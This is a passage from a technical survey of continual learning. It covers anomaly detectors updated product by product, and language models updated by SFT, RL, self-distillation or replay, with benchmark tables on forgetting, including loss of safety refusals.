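2. It selects the product whose keys match best and runs the image again with that product's prompt.
3. It measures how far each patch is from the nearest vector in that product's bank. The largest distance, after a small correction, is the anomaly score.

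The program fills the bank so that no normal patch is far from a stored one, usually by repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already in the bank. This should protect rare normal cases such as the green bottles, which a generator tends to lose. But an unnoticed defect in the training images is also far from everything else, so it is likely to enter the bank early.

UCAD trains its prompts on defect-free images. Segment Anything divides each image into regions, and training makes features from the same region more alike and features from different regions less alike. After training on 15 MVTec AD products, UCAD reached an image AUROC of 93.0% and lost 1.0 point to forgetting. On VisA, it reached 87.4% and lost 3.9 points. Since the stored parts never change, the losses presumably come from old images that match a newer product's keys.

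Without this training, the scores were 89.4% and 78.6%. Quadrupling the size of the untrained version's banks raised the scores to 92.9% and 86.0%, so extra storage can make up for most of the missing training. Storage for all 15 products took up only 23 MB. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (Li, 2026) adds text to such banks because images alone may not capture what is normal in a complex scene. Whether a feature bank counts as stored data remains disputed.

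### Choosing the right part

UCAD's selection rule takes each stored key, finds the most similar patch in the test image, and adds up the distances. This can penalise the correct product. For example, if the keys for bottles include both clear and green glass, a picture of a clear bottle has no patch that matches the green keys, so their distances count against bottles.

Chae and colleagues reverse the direction. Their rule, geometry-consistent routing, takes 32 patches from the test image and finds the nearest stored vector for each. For product c, the average distance is

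r_c(x) = (1/32) Σ_p min_k ‖q_p(x) − μ_{c,k}‖ / √d

where q_p(x) is the feature vector of patch p, μ_{c,k} is the k-th vector in the product's bank, and d is the number of features. The system selects the product with the smallest average. Stored vectors that match nothing in the image no longer count against a product.

To test the rule, they changed only the selection and kept the network, banks and scoring the same. They also tried a simpler rule, which compares one feature vector for the whole image with each product's average.

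| Dataset | Selection rule | Correct product | Pixel precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | UCAD's | 88.64% | 34.45% |
| MVTec AD | Whole-image average | 100% | 43.47% |
| MVTec AD | Geometry-consistent | 100% | 43.47% |
| VisA | UCAD's | 79.46% | 11.06% |
| VisA | Whole-image average | 99.81% | 22.05% |
| VisA | Geometry-consistent | 100% | 23.61% |

On VisA, UCAD's rule chose the wrong product for about a fifth of the images and lost more than half of the pixel precision. The whole-image rule got only four of the 2,162 images wrong, but those errors lowered the result by 1.55 points. In the DNE tests, a much higher share of wrong choices had almost no effect on image AUROC. An engineer therefore has to measure the effect on detection as well as the share of correct choices.

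Better features make the choice easier. With DINOv3, a newer pretrained network, all three rules made no mistakes on MVTec AD, and UCAD's rule got only two VisA images wrong.

### Keeping a separate detector for each product

After solving selection on these benchmarks, Chae and colleagues tested how well a system works if it never changes an old detector. One version stored a bank of 196 DINOv3 features for each product. Another trained a separate neural detector, Dinomaly, for each product and then froze it. Geometry-consistent routing again chose the right product for every test image in both datasets.

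| | Feature banks | Separate Dinomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Image AUROC, MVTec AD | 96.22% | 99.75% |
| Image AUROC, VisA | 82.58% | 98.93% |
| Pixel precision, MVTec AD | 57.07% | 68.95% |
| Pixel precision, VisA | 29.94% | 50.70% |
| Storage added per product | 0.6 MB | 246 MB |
| Preparation per product | 23 seconds | about 22 minutes |

These are strong results for a method whose only protection against forgetting is leaving the old parts unchanged. The Dinomaly detectors beat ReplayCAD's image AUROC by more than five points on MVTec AD and more than ten on VisA, though ReplayCAD used a different detector design and evaluation code. The gap between the two columns on VisA shows that the choice of detector can matter more than the method of updating it.

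Fifteen Dinomaly detectors take up 4.39 GB, which a factory server can easily hold but a small device may not. Feature banks add so little that the frozen network takes up most of the storage. The network is 343 MB, about the size of 570 banks.

Shrinking the banks therefore saves little memory and can greatly reduce precision. Chae and colleagues limited the total number of stored features, so each product's bank shrank as others were added. By the fifteenth product, each bank had gone from 196 features to 13. Pixel precision on MVTec AD fell from 57.07% to 28.45%, even though selection was still perfect. This saved only 8.4 MB. Banks with 1,024 features from the start reached 59.89% and took up 47 MB in total.

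Adding UCAD's trained prompts to the DINOv3 banks raised image AUROC on VisA from 82.58% to 87.55% with the true product given. With an older network trained on ImageNet, adding the prompts lowered it from 78.48% to 72.49%. Prompt training is therefore worth testing but is not a safe default.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the old products in their study never changed in appearance and that the training images came with product labels. If last year's bottles start to look different, a frozen bottle detector will misjudge them even if the system always selects the right detector.

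### Low-rank adapters

An adapter makes a new part smaller by storing only a change to an existing network. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced for language models. If a frozen layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted layer for product t uses

W + B_t A_t

where B_t has m rows and r columns, and A_t has r rows and n columns. Training changes only B_t and A_t. B_t starts at zero, so a new product begins with exactly the frozen layer's behaviour.

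For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, an adapter of rank r has r(m + n) weights instead of mn. If the layer has 384 inputs and 384 outputs, a rank of 16 gives 12,288 weights instead of 147,456, or one-twelfth as many. However, the adapter can then change the layer's output along at most 16 directions.

Flows are an awkward place for adapters, because every step has to remain invertible and the program has to be able to compute its determinant. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DeCoFlow*, get around this by using coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, z₁ and z₂, and outputs

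y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁)

where s and t are small neural networks. To reverse the layer, the program recomputes s and t from y₁, subtracts t from y₂ and divides by exp(s). It never has to invert s or t themselves, so they can contain anything, including adapters. The log-determinant is just the sum of the outputs of s.

For example, if z₁ is 1, z₂ is 2, s outputs 0 and t outputs 3, then y₂ is 5, and subtracting 3 recovers z₂. If an adapter changes the output of t to 4, y₂ becomes 6, and subtracting 4 still recovers z₂.

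DeCoFlow learns a series of products as follows:

1. It trains a flow with adapters on the first product, then freezes the flow.
2. For each later product, it trains new adapters inside s and t, a rescaling of the inputs and a few small coupling layers at the end.
3. During training, it gives most of the weight to the 2% of patches that fit worst, which lie at the edge of the normal distribution.
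4. It stores the mean and covariance of the product's features. For a test image, it selects the product with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from the mean relative to the spread in each direction.

On MVTec AD, DeCoFlow adds 2.27 million parameters for each product, or about 9 MB at four bytes per parameter. It reached 98.4% image AUROC and 58.2% pixel precision on MVTec AD, and 93.0% and 37.0% on VisA. Im and colleagues used a different pretrained network for each dataset, and the one used for MVTec AD would have given 88.6% on VisA.

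The adapters detected anomalies as well as full-sized changes to the same layers, which needed 4.7 times as many parameters. The final coupling layers mattered much more, and without them image AUROC on MVTec AD fell to 88.3%.

Freezing the weights and adding adapters worked much less well in other kinds of detector. An autoencoder reached only 68% on MVTec AD and a VAE 65%, although neither forgot anything. Im and colleagues blame a mismatch between the frozen encoder and the adapted decoder. They put adapters only in the decoders, so adapting the encoders too might work better. Until someone tests that, an engineer with a VAE has more reason to store a separate copy of the model for each product.

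DeCoFlow also depends on selecting the correct adapter. When Im and colleagues deliberately sent 5% of MVTec AD images to the wrong adapter, pixel precision fell from 56.9% to 30.2%. Without these deliberate errors, selection was perfect on both datasets. Even in the closest case, a type of circuit board, the second-nearest product was 2.58 times as far away as the right one. A factory with dozens of similar circuit boards would have smaller margins. DeCoFlow did much worse on VisA, at 78.0% image AUROC, when tasks mixed several products from the start.

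### When an old product changes

Weatherly and Lin's drift tests cover the case that Chae and colleagues left out. Their own method, DINOSaur, keeps a separate bank of stored features for each of 196 image positions. It compares a patch only with stored features from up to three positions away, so a texture that is normal at a bottle's rim can still count as a defect at its base. For each new task, it stores another set of banks and the average whole-image feature vector, which it uses for selection.

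The table gives final image AUROC and the time to inspect one image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. In the drift tests, each step counts as a task.

| Detector | 15 products | Colour drift | Blur drift | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur | 96.8% | 92.8% | 89.1% | 92 ms |
| PatchCore with replay | 92.5% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 119 ms |
| UCAD | 79.8% | 56.6% | 58.2% | 957 ms |
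| EfficientAD with replay | 52.9% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 35 ms |
| IUF | 50.8% | 52.1% | 51.6% | out of memory |
| DNE | 50.0% | 52.0% | 55.5% | 61 ms |

The two best methods, DINOSaur and PatchCore, both use a frozen network and a feature bank, so freezing can't explain DINOSaur's lead over PatchCore. DINOSaur's newer pretrained network may explain much of it. The detectors that trained their networks on each task (DNE, IUF and EfficientAD) stayed near chance.

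Forgetting was small for every method in the drift tests, but most of the detectors had learned little to begin with. Under colour drift, DINOSaur lost nothing and UCAD lost 3.0 points.

UCAD's results are hard to interpret. Weatherly and Lin measured 79.8% on MVTec AD, compared with 93.0% in the original paper, but they used a smaller network and different training settings. They attribute the long inspection time to Segment Anything, which the original method runs only on training images, so inspection could be considerably faster without it.

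DINOSaur adapts to a new task on the Jetson in under 30 seconds because it needs only one pass through the training images. On a Raspberry Pi 5, which has no suitable graphics processor, it takes 0.63 seconds per image, while IUF takes 3.7 seconds.

In the drift tests, DINOSaur received the training images in ten separate steps and built new banks for each. A factory would have to decide when to add a bank, so the tests are still easier than real drift in this respect. The banks for each step take up about 7 MB, so adding a new set every week would take about 370 MB a year. Weatherly and Lin did not test DINOSaur with only its first set of banks, so it is unclear how much the other nine sets helped.

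### When nobody marks the boundaries

*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes task-free learning as learning from a stream of data that may change gradually and has no separate tasks. There are no task labels in training or in use. Faber and colleagues note that calendar boundaries need not mark real changes, so adding a part every day could leave the system with many near-copies of one part.

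One solution is to add a part only when the data look new. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, did this with a growing set of neural networks, each responsible for part of the data. Ye, Bors and Zhang, in *Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Learning for Lifelong Generative Modelling* (2025), apply the idea to diffusion models:

1. The system keeps the most recent images in a buffer and trains its newest diffusion model on them.
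2. Once the buffer is full, it compares each new batch with a few stored images from every diffusion model.
3. If the batch is far enough from all of them, it freezes the newest model, starts another and empties the buffer.
4. When the stream ends, it removes models that largely duplicate others.

To compare two images quickly, the program treats each as the Gaussian produced by adding a little noise, which is centred near that image. It then computes a divergence between the two Gaussians and averages this divergence over pairs of images.

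This average can be high because the data are varied, even when they aren't new. If the measure is the squared difference, it averages 2 for two random readings from N(0,1) and 18 for one reading from N(0,1) and one from N(4,1). But it also averages 18 for two readings from the same broad distribution, N(0,9). A varied product could therefore keep triggering new models. Slow drift could fail to trigger any. If each batch barely differs from the last, the newest model may keep adapting to the drift and forget the earlier data.

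In tests by Ye and colleagues, the mixture's final FID on CIFAR-10 was 82.1, compared with 107.3 for a single diffusion model trained on stored samples of the stream. They tested generation and reconstruction but not anomaly detection. The system is not rehearsal-free, because it keeps a few real images for each diffusion model and trains a second network on those images.

Kong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection*, use one trainable layer for image-level detection and share it among all products instead of adding parts. Their method, NC-TFAD, places this layer of 147,456 weights after a frozen network. The layer turns each image into a vector of length 1. Training moves the vectors of normal images towards one fixed direction, whatever the product, and those of damaged images towards the opposite direction. The method has no real defects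 to train on, so it makes damaged images by recolouring, blurring or shuffling small regions of normal ones.

The shared layer can still forget, but its targets stay fixed, and the system doesn't have to select a product. On a stream that showed each MVTec AD image only once, NC-TFAD reached 82.1% image AUROC. UCAD reached 72.1% on the same stream, down from 93.0% with known boundaries. In a separate test with three random seeds, NC-TFAD averaged 79.8%.

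Forgetting seems to explain very little of the remaining gap to the best detectors. The average was 80.0% when Kong and colleagues mixed all the products together, which removes the sequence of tasks, and 79.5% with one product at a time. The type of artificial damage matters much more. The method reached only 56.6% with blurred regions alone, compared with 79.2% with shuffled regions alone.

The VisA results, 77.7% for NC-TFAD and 54.7% for UCAD, are probably not comparable, because the test sets seem to differ. A detector that gives every image the same score has an average precision equal to the share of defective images. DYSON, one of the competing methods, appears to have done this, since its AUROC was exactly 50% for every product. Its average precision was 12%, but about 55% of the images in the standard VisA test set are defective. The tests of DYSON and NC-TFAD therefore seem to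 have included thousands of extra normal images, presumably from the training set. UCAD's average precision of 64% fits the standard test set.

NC-TFAD also needs slightly more information than a task-free stream provides. It damages objects and flat textures in different ways, so it requires an indication of which one each image shows. The stream still switched abruptly from one product to the next, so the test provides little evidence about gradual drift.

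A feature bank of fixed size can also learn from a stream. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Bounded Continuation of Greedy Sampling for Continual Anomaly Detection*, add representative new features to the bank, then select from the enlarged bank to bring it back to its size limit. On 11 sequences of MVTec AD and VisA products, they report that their method had the best results of those compared and that its performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. The limit still has to be generous, given how much precision Chae and colleagues lost with about 200 features for 15 products. A fixed limit also removes the main advantage of freezing, because the scores of old products can change each time the bank discards old features.

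## Updating a deployed language model

A company that adapts a language model often has only the finished weights, whereas a factory that updates a bottle detector usually knows what its old data looked like. The language model's developer does not share the original training text, which would in any case be too large to train on again for every update. A language model also has more abilities to lose than a detector. It can follow instructions, write code, recall facts and refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can list everything it can do.

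The company has one advantage over the factory. Public benchmarks cover many of these abilities, so it can measure forgetting without the old data. Researchers often average the scores from six of them: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, MMLU for knowledge, TruthfulQA for avoiding popular misconceptions, IFEval for following precise instructions, and HumanEval for programming. An ability that no benchmark covers can still disappear unnoticed.

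Methods designed for smaller networks may not carry over to large language models. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on seven language tasks in turn. EWC, which uses a Fisher penalty to limit forgetting, had a final average of 22.68, against 36.45 for naive fine-tuning, which has no such protection. Liu and colleagues blame poor estimates of the Fisher information. But EWC beat naive fine-tuning on three tasks and scored zero on two others, including the last. Forgetting can't explain the zero on the last task, since no training followed it, so the penalty may have been strong enough to prevent learning.

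### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on questions x with fixed answers y, written by people or another model, by minimising −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

In on-policy training, the current model writes the training answers itself. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most common form. One popular version, GRPO, works as follows:

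1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.
4. The updated model writes the next set of answers.

Both approaches can teach a model to answer correctly, but they may lead to different solutions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 40% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Training only on the model's own correct answers pushes it towards 80% A and 20% B. If all the supplied answers are in style B, SFT pushes the model towards 100% B. Both new models are always right, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is log 2 (0.69) in the first case and log 10 (2.3) in the second.

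### Forgetting and distance from the old model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference explains why RL forgets less. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use (choosing the right software call). They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for moving away from the old model.

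A model that learns little also forgets little, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As RL raised scores on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by forgetting a great deal, especially in mathematics.

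They looked for the cause in a much smaller network, which they could train to completion many times. They first trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. The table shows how well different measures of change predicted forgetting, with an R² of 1 meaning a perfect prediction.

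| Change between the old and new models | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new), on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new ‖ old), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs, on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The best predictor needs only the old model and the new data, so a company with no old data could monitor it during an update. In the language models, the same measure gave an R² of 0.71.

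Two further experiments suggest that the distance matters more than the training method. In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the old model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from a model trained with RL matched RL's trade-off.

They also tested whether RL's advantage comes from learning from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, training only on the current model's correct answers gave a trade-off similar to GRPO's. A method that trained on both correct and wrong answers, none of them generated by the current model, gave a trade-off like SFT's.

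Their theory extends the example of the two styles. Discarding the old model's wrong answers leaves the distribution with the smallest KL(new ‖ old) among all distributions that are always right. Under simplifying assumptions, repeated RL updates converge to the closest correct solution the model can represent. The KL divergence in this theory takes the two models in the opposite order from the one that predicted forgetting best, but both versions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task should damage unrelated abilities.

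### A weaker link in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they found a looser connection between forgetting and KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The answers for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points.

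| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved more than GRPO on IFEval, but in every comparison it lost more performance on other tasks. Removing GRPO's usual penalty on distance from the old model made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. A simpler RL algorithm, which does not compare answers with each other as GRPO does, learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data.

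Chen and colleagues explain this with mixtures of Gaussians like those in the bottle and cable example. If the model is a single Gaussian, it has to move away from the old data to fit the new, and RL forgets slightly more than SFT. If the model has two components, one on the old data and a spare one nearer the new data, RL can move the spare component and leave the other almost unchanged. SFT trains only on new data, so it also takes probability away from the old component. A pretrained language model presumably resembles the second case, because it can already do something close to most new tasks. When Chen and colleagues moved the new data further from the spare component, RL began to forget as well.

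They then measured KL(old ‖ new) on the training task for their two smallest models. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across all methods and tasks, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The curved fit in *RL's Razor* explains 71%.

Part of the disagreement comes from pooling results from different tasks. KL values after SFT were between 9 and 61 on IFEval and MMLU but around 850 to 1,250 on Countdown, where forgetting was not much worse. Within each task, the published figures give correlations between KL and forgetting of about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, although each correlation is based on only six results.

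These higher correlations arise mostly because RL had lower KL and less forgetting than the other methods. Chen and colleagues also tested Self-SFT, a version of SFT that trains on correct answers written by the original model. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less. KL is therefore a useful warning sign, but a poor way to choose between two similar updates.

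The results for Self-SFT are also hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Its training data come from exactly the distribution that the theory identifies as the closest correct one, yet it caused far more forgetting than RL. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Training on data from that distribution is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. One possible reason is that the model overfits a fixed set of answers, since it sees at most five per question and sees the same ones again in the second pass.

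In Iterative-SFT, the current model generates new answers at the start of each pass through the data and is then trained on the correct ones. This matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. It takes less compute than RL because the model generates new answers once per pass instead of at every step.

### Learning rates, targets and old prompts

A later paper, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), questions whether on-policy data are the main cause. It compares on-policy and off-policy training in distillation from a teacher model's next-token probabilities. On-policy answers gave no consistent advantage, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, mattered much more. With forward KL as the training loss, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting and only slightly reduced performance on the new task.

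Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate kept Self-SFT from reaching the same performance on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. The teacher's full probabilities carry more information than a single answer, which may be why distillation can succeed with smaller steps. Either way, a company can test a low learning rate at little expense before investing in RL.

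The size of the shift also doesn't fully explain forgetting. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation, using a measure of distance other than KL. The two models moved almost exactly the same distance, but the SFT model kept 83% of its old performance, while the distilled model kept 95%.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a likely reason. It proves that the loss of reward on an old task has an upper bound that depends on the KL divergence between the two models on that task's own prompts. Keeping the models close on new prompts protects the old task only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. An update that barely changes a model's chemistry answers could still disrupt its code, or the reverse.

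The theory also depends on the update's objective. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while mixing in a fraction λ of old examples, as in generative replay, keeps that share at λ. RL retains the old behaviour in this analysis because its target explicitly includes it. The analysis gives RL a penalty for moving away from the old model, so it doesn't fully explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little forgetting without such a penalty.

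RL can also cause losses that don't show up in average accuracy. A model may become more likely to solve a typical problem on the first attempt but lose the ability to solve harder problems that it used to solve occasionally. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts the problems that a model solves at least once in up to 128 attempts. When the model's own earlier successes were replayed during RL, it remained able to solve more of these problems than after standard RL.

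### Using the model as its own teacher

RL needs a way to score answers, which a company may not have for medical advice or customer letters. On-policy self-distillation needs only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the fact that a language model can often imitate an example in its prompt without any training:

1. The student, which is the model being updated, sees a question and writes an answer.
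2. The teacher, a slowly changing copy of the same model, sees the question together with an expert's answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Eventually the student answers as if it had seen the example. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A frozen teacher did worse because its weights did not incorporate what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

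The method works only if the teacher is both correct and close to the old model. On tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the tasks on its own and all of them when given the expert's answer. With that answer, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

The table gives accuracy on each new task and the average over the six old benchmarks, in percent. "SFT, then repair" adds a second stage that trains the model to match the original model's outputs on general prompts.

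| Method | Chemistry: new, old | Tool use: new, old | Medicine: new, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 32.1, 65.5 | 42.9, 65.5 | 30.1, 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2, 53.4 | 63.2, 56.0 | 35.5, 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0, 60.2 | 63.1, 63.7 | 35.6, 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2, 64.5 | 70.6, 65.4 | 40.2, 65.4 |

Models trained with self-distillation learned the most and forgot the least in all three cases. After chemistry training, their average score on old tasks fell by only one point, but within that average, IFEval fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. SFT lowered IFEval to 35.3%.

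Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its performance on the new task, so the table may omit gentler SFT runs that forgot less. But self-distillation also gave the better trade-off across the range of settings they tried. When they trained a model on all three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, whereas with SFT it lost each skill once training moved on to the next.

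Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better by four and seven points, respectively. The method had difficulty teaching models to write out their reasoning if they did not already do so. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) favours combining the weights of separately trained models instead.

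### Rehearsing text that the model writes

A language model can also write its own data for generative replay, as in LAMOL (2020). Self-synthesized rehearsal (2024) uses a second language model to improve the generated examples and select the best ones. Without old prompts, however, the model may never generate examples of a rare task.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, solve this by keeping some old prompts and deleting the answers. Before each update, a frozen copy of the old model answers the saved prompts again. The new model then learns the new task while matching the copy's next-token probabilities at every point in those answers. The loss for a saved prompt c is

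L_new + β Σ KL(p_old(· | c, y_<s) ‖ p_new(· | c, y_<s))

Here y_<s is the part of the old model's answer before token s, and β sets the weight on old behaviour. If the answers are random samples from the old model, the average of this sum is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. In their Qwen tests, Li and colleagues used only one answer per prompt, produced by taking the most likely token at each step, so they controlled the divergence only along that answer.

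They first trained a small language model with 219 million parameters on four sets of facts in sequence, keeping 64 prompts per set. The final average loss was 1.11, compared with 2.93 for naive fine-tuning and 0.81 for joint training. With the sets in reverse order, the loss was 0.89, compared with 2.17 for naive fine-tuning.

A two-task test separated the benefit of matching probabilities from the benefit of rehearsal. Training the new model on the old model's answers as fixed text gave an average loss of 0.291. Training it to match the old model's probabilities along the same answers lowered the loss to 0.237. As with images, the old model's predictions were a better target than a single finished example.

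A lower loss did not always mean better answers. Li and colleagues taught Qwen3 models to solve school mathematics problems, then trained them on summaries and creative writing. The table shows the share of mathematics problems the models answered correctly.

| Model size | Before later training | After, naive fine-tuning | After, condition-anchored distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
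| 1.7 billion | 46.2% | 30.4% | 24.0% |
| 4 billion (archived run) | 75.8% | 8.4% | 74.3% |

The two smaller models kept the required answer format in about 89% of cases, compared with less than 1% after naive fine-tuning. Their answers still looked like solutions but were correct much less often. The largest model kept nearly all its ability, but its result comes from an earlier run, so model size may not be the only difference.

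On the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 64.5 at the end of training, compared with 59.7 for naive fine-tuning and 62.6 for replay of 50 stored examples. The lead over replay is uncertain because both methods' scores varied by about two points across three runs.

Keeping prompts only partly solves the problem of missing data. The method is not strictly rehearsal-free, and a patient's question to a hospital chatbot may be more sensitive than the reply. A company that never had the original prompts could write new ones, but the method would then protect only the abilities that those prompts exercise.

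### Losing safety training

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and an update can weaken this behaviour even if the new data are harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a structural property of fine-tuning, because the weight changes from such data can still damage safety training. It adds that most work on forgetting aims to protect task performance rather than refusals.

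Methods from that work can still help. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tunes three models on mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and compares ways to preserve their safety training, including EWC, output distillation, replay and model merging. These methods preserved safety effectively, even when the new data contained some harmful examples.

A method called DER gave the best balance between safety and the new task. It stores old examples with the old model's outputs and trains the new model to reproduce those outputs. A company without the original safety data can't use DER in that form. It could write its own test requests and record the old model's refusals before the update, but these may not cover everything the developer's training did.

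Any test of an update should report safety separately, because an average can hide a large loss on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their old tasks, so RL's small average losses are encouraging, but the averages alone do not show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Leaving the weights alone

A company can avoid all of these losses in the weights by storing new knowledge outside the model. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues compared retrieval with training, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. The second column counts answers with every detail correct, and the third covers questions that depend only indirectly on the new facts.

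| Method | Fully correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval of the correct article | 91% | 100% |

Retrieval, which changes no weights, did slightly better than the best training method. But the test always supplied the correct article, and a real search program sometimes fails to find it. Self-distillation has the advantage of needing no search or longer prompt after training.

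Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, can also keep notes on earlier work. Space in the prompt is limited, so an old lesson helps only if the system retrieves it at the right time. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests several designs, including a full history of past work, a notepad that the model edits, and a program that extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant.

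The review *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that specialised memory systems help only in some cases, and that simply keeping earlier work in the prompt can match or beat them. In some cases, raw records of past attempts make an agent worse at new tasks, while general lessons drawn from those records do not.

Whether memory appears to help also depends on the test. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks could reuse evidence, partial solutions or procedures from earlier ones. Memory designs showed clear differences in how well they learned on these sequences, but hardly any on ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee anything to reuse. On ordinary sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse.

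An agent with frozen weights can therefore still lose performance, but the operator can reverse the loss by removing the notes. Removing a fact is also simpler than with a trained model, since deleting a document removes it completely from the store. But the store keeps the text itself, so it cannot help a company that has to delete the new data after using them.

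## Choosing the balance and releasing the update

Most update methods have a setting that trades old performance against new, such as the strength of EWC's penalty or the replay weight λ. Adjusting it moves an anomaly detector between stability and plasticity. The best setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how much of the incoming data still resembles the old data, neither of which AUROC reflects.

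### Putting a price on errors

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 items on a production line are defective. A false alarm costs $5, because someone has to inspect the item again, and a missed defect costs $2,000. An engineer has trained two versions of a detector. The stable version has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5% on old data, but 10% and 20% on new data. The plastic version's rates are 4% and 10% on old data, and 1% and 5% on new data. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 items.

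| Version and data | False alarms | Missed defects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, old data | 99.9 ($499.50) | 0.5 ($1,000) | $1,499.50 |
| Stable, new data | 999 ($4,995) | 2 ($4,000) | $8,995 |
| Plastic, old data | 399.6 ($1,998) | 1 ($2,000) | $3,998 |
| Plastic, new data | 99.9 ($499.50) | 0.5 ($1,000) | $1,499.50 |

The stable version saves $2,498.50 on old data, and the plastic version saves $7,495.50 on new data. If w is the share of items that come from the old distribution, the two cost the same when

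2,498.50w = 7,495.50(1 − w)

This gives w = 0.75, so the plastic version is cheaper unless more than 75% of the traffic is old. If traffic is split evenly between old and new, the plastic version costs about $2,749 per 10,000 items, compared with $5,247 for the stable version.

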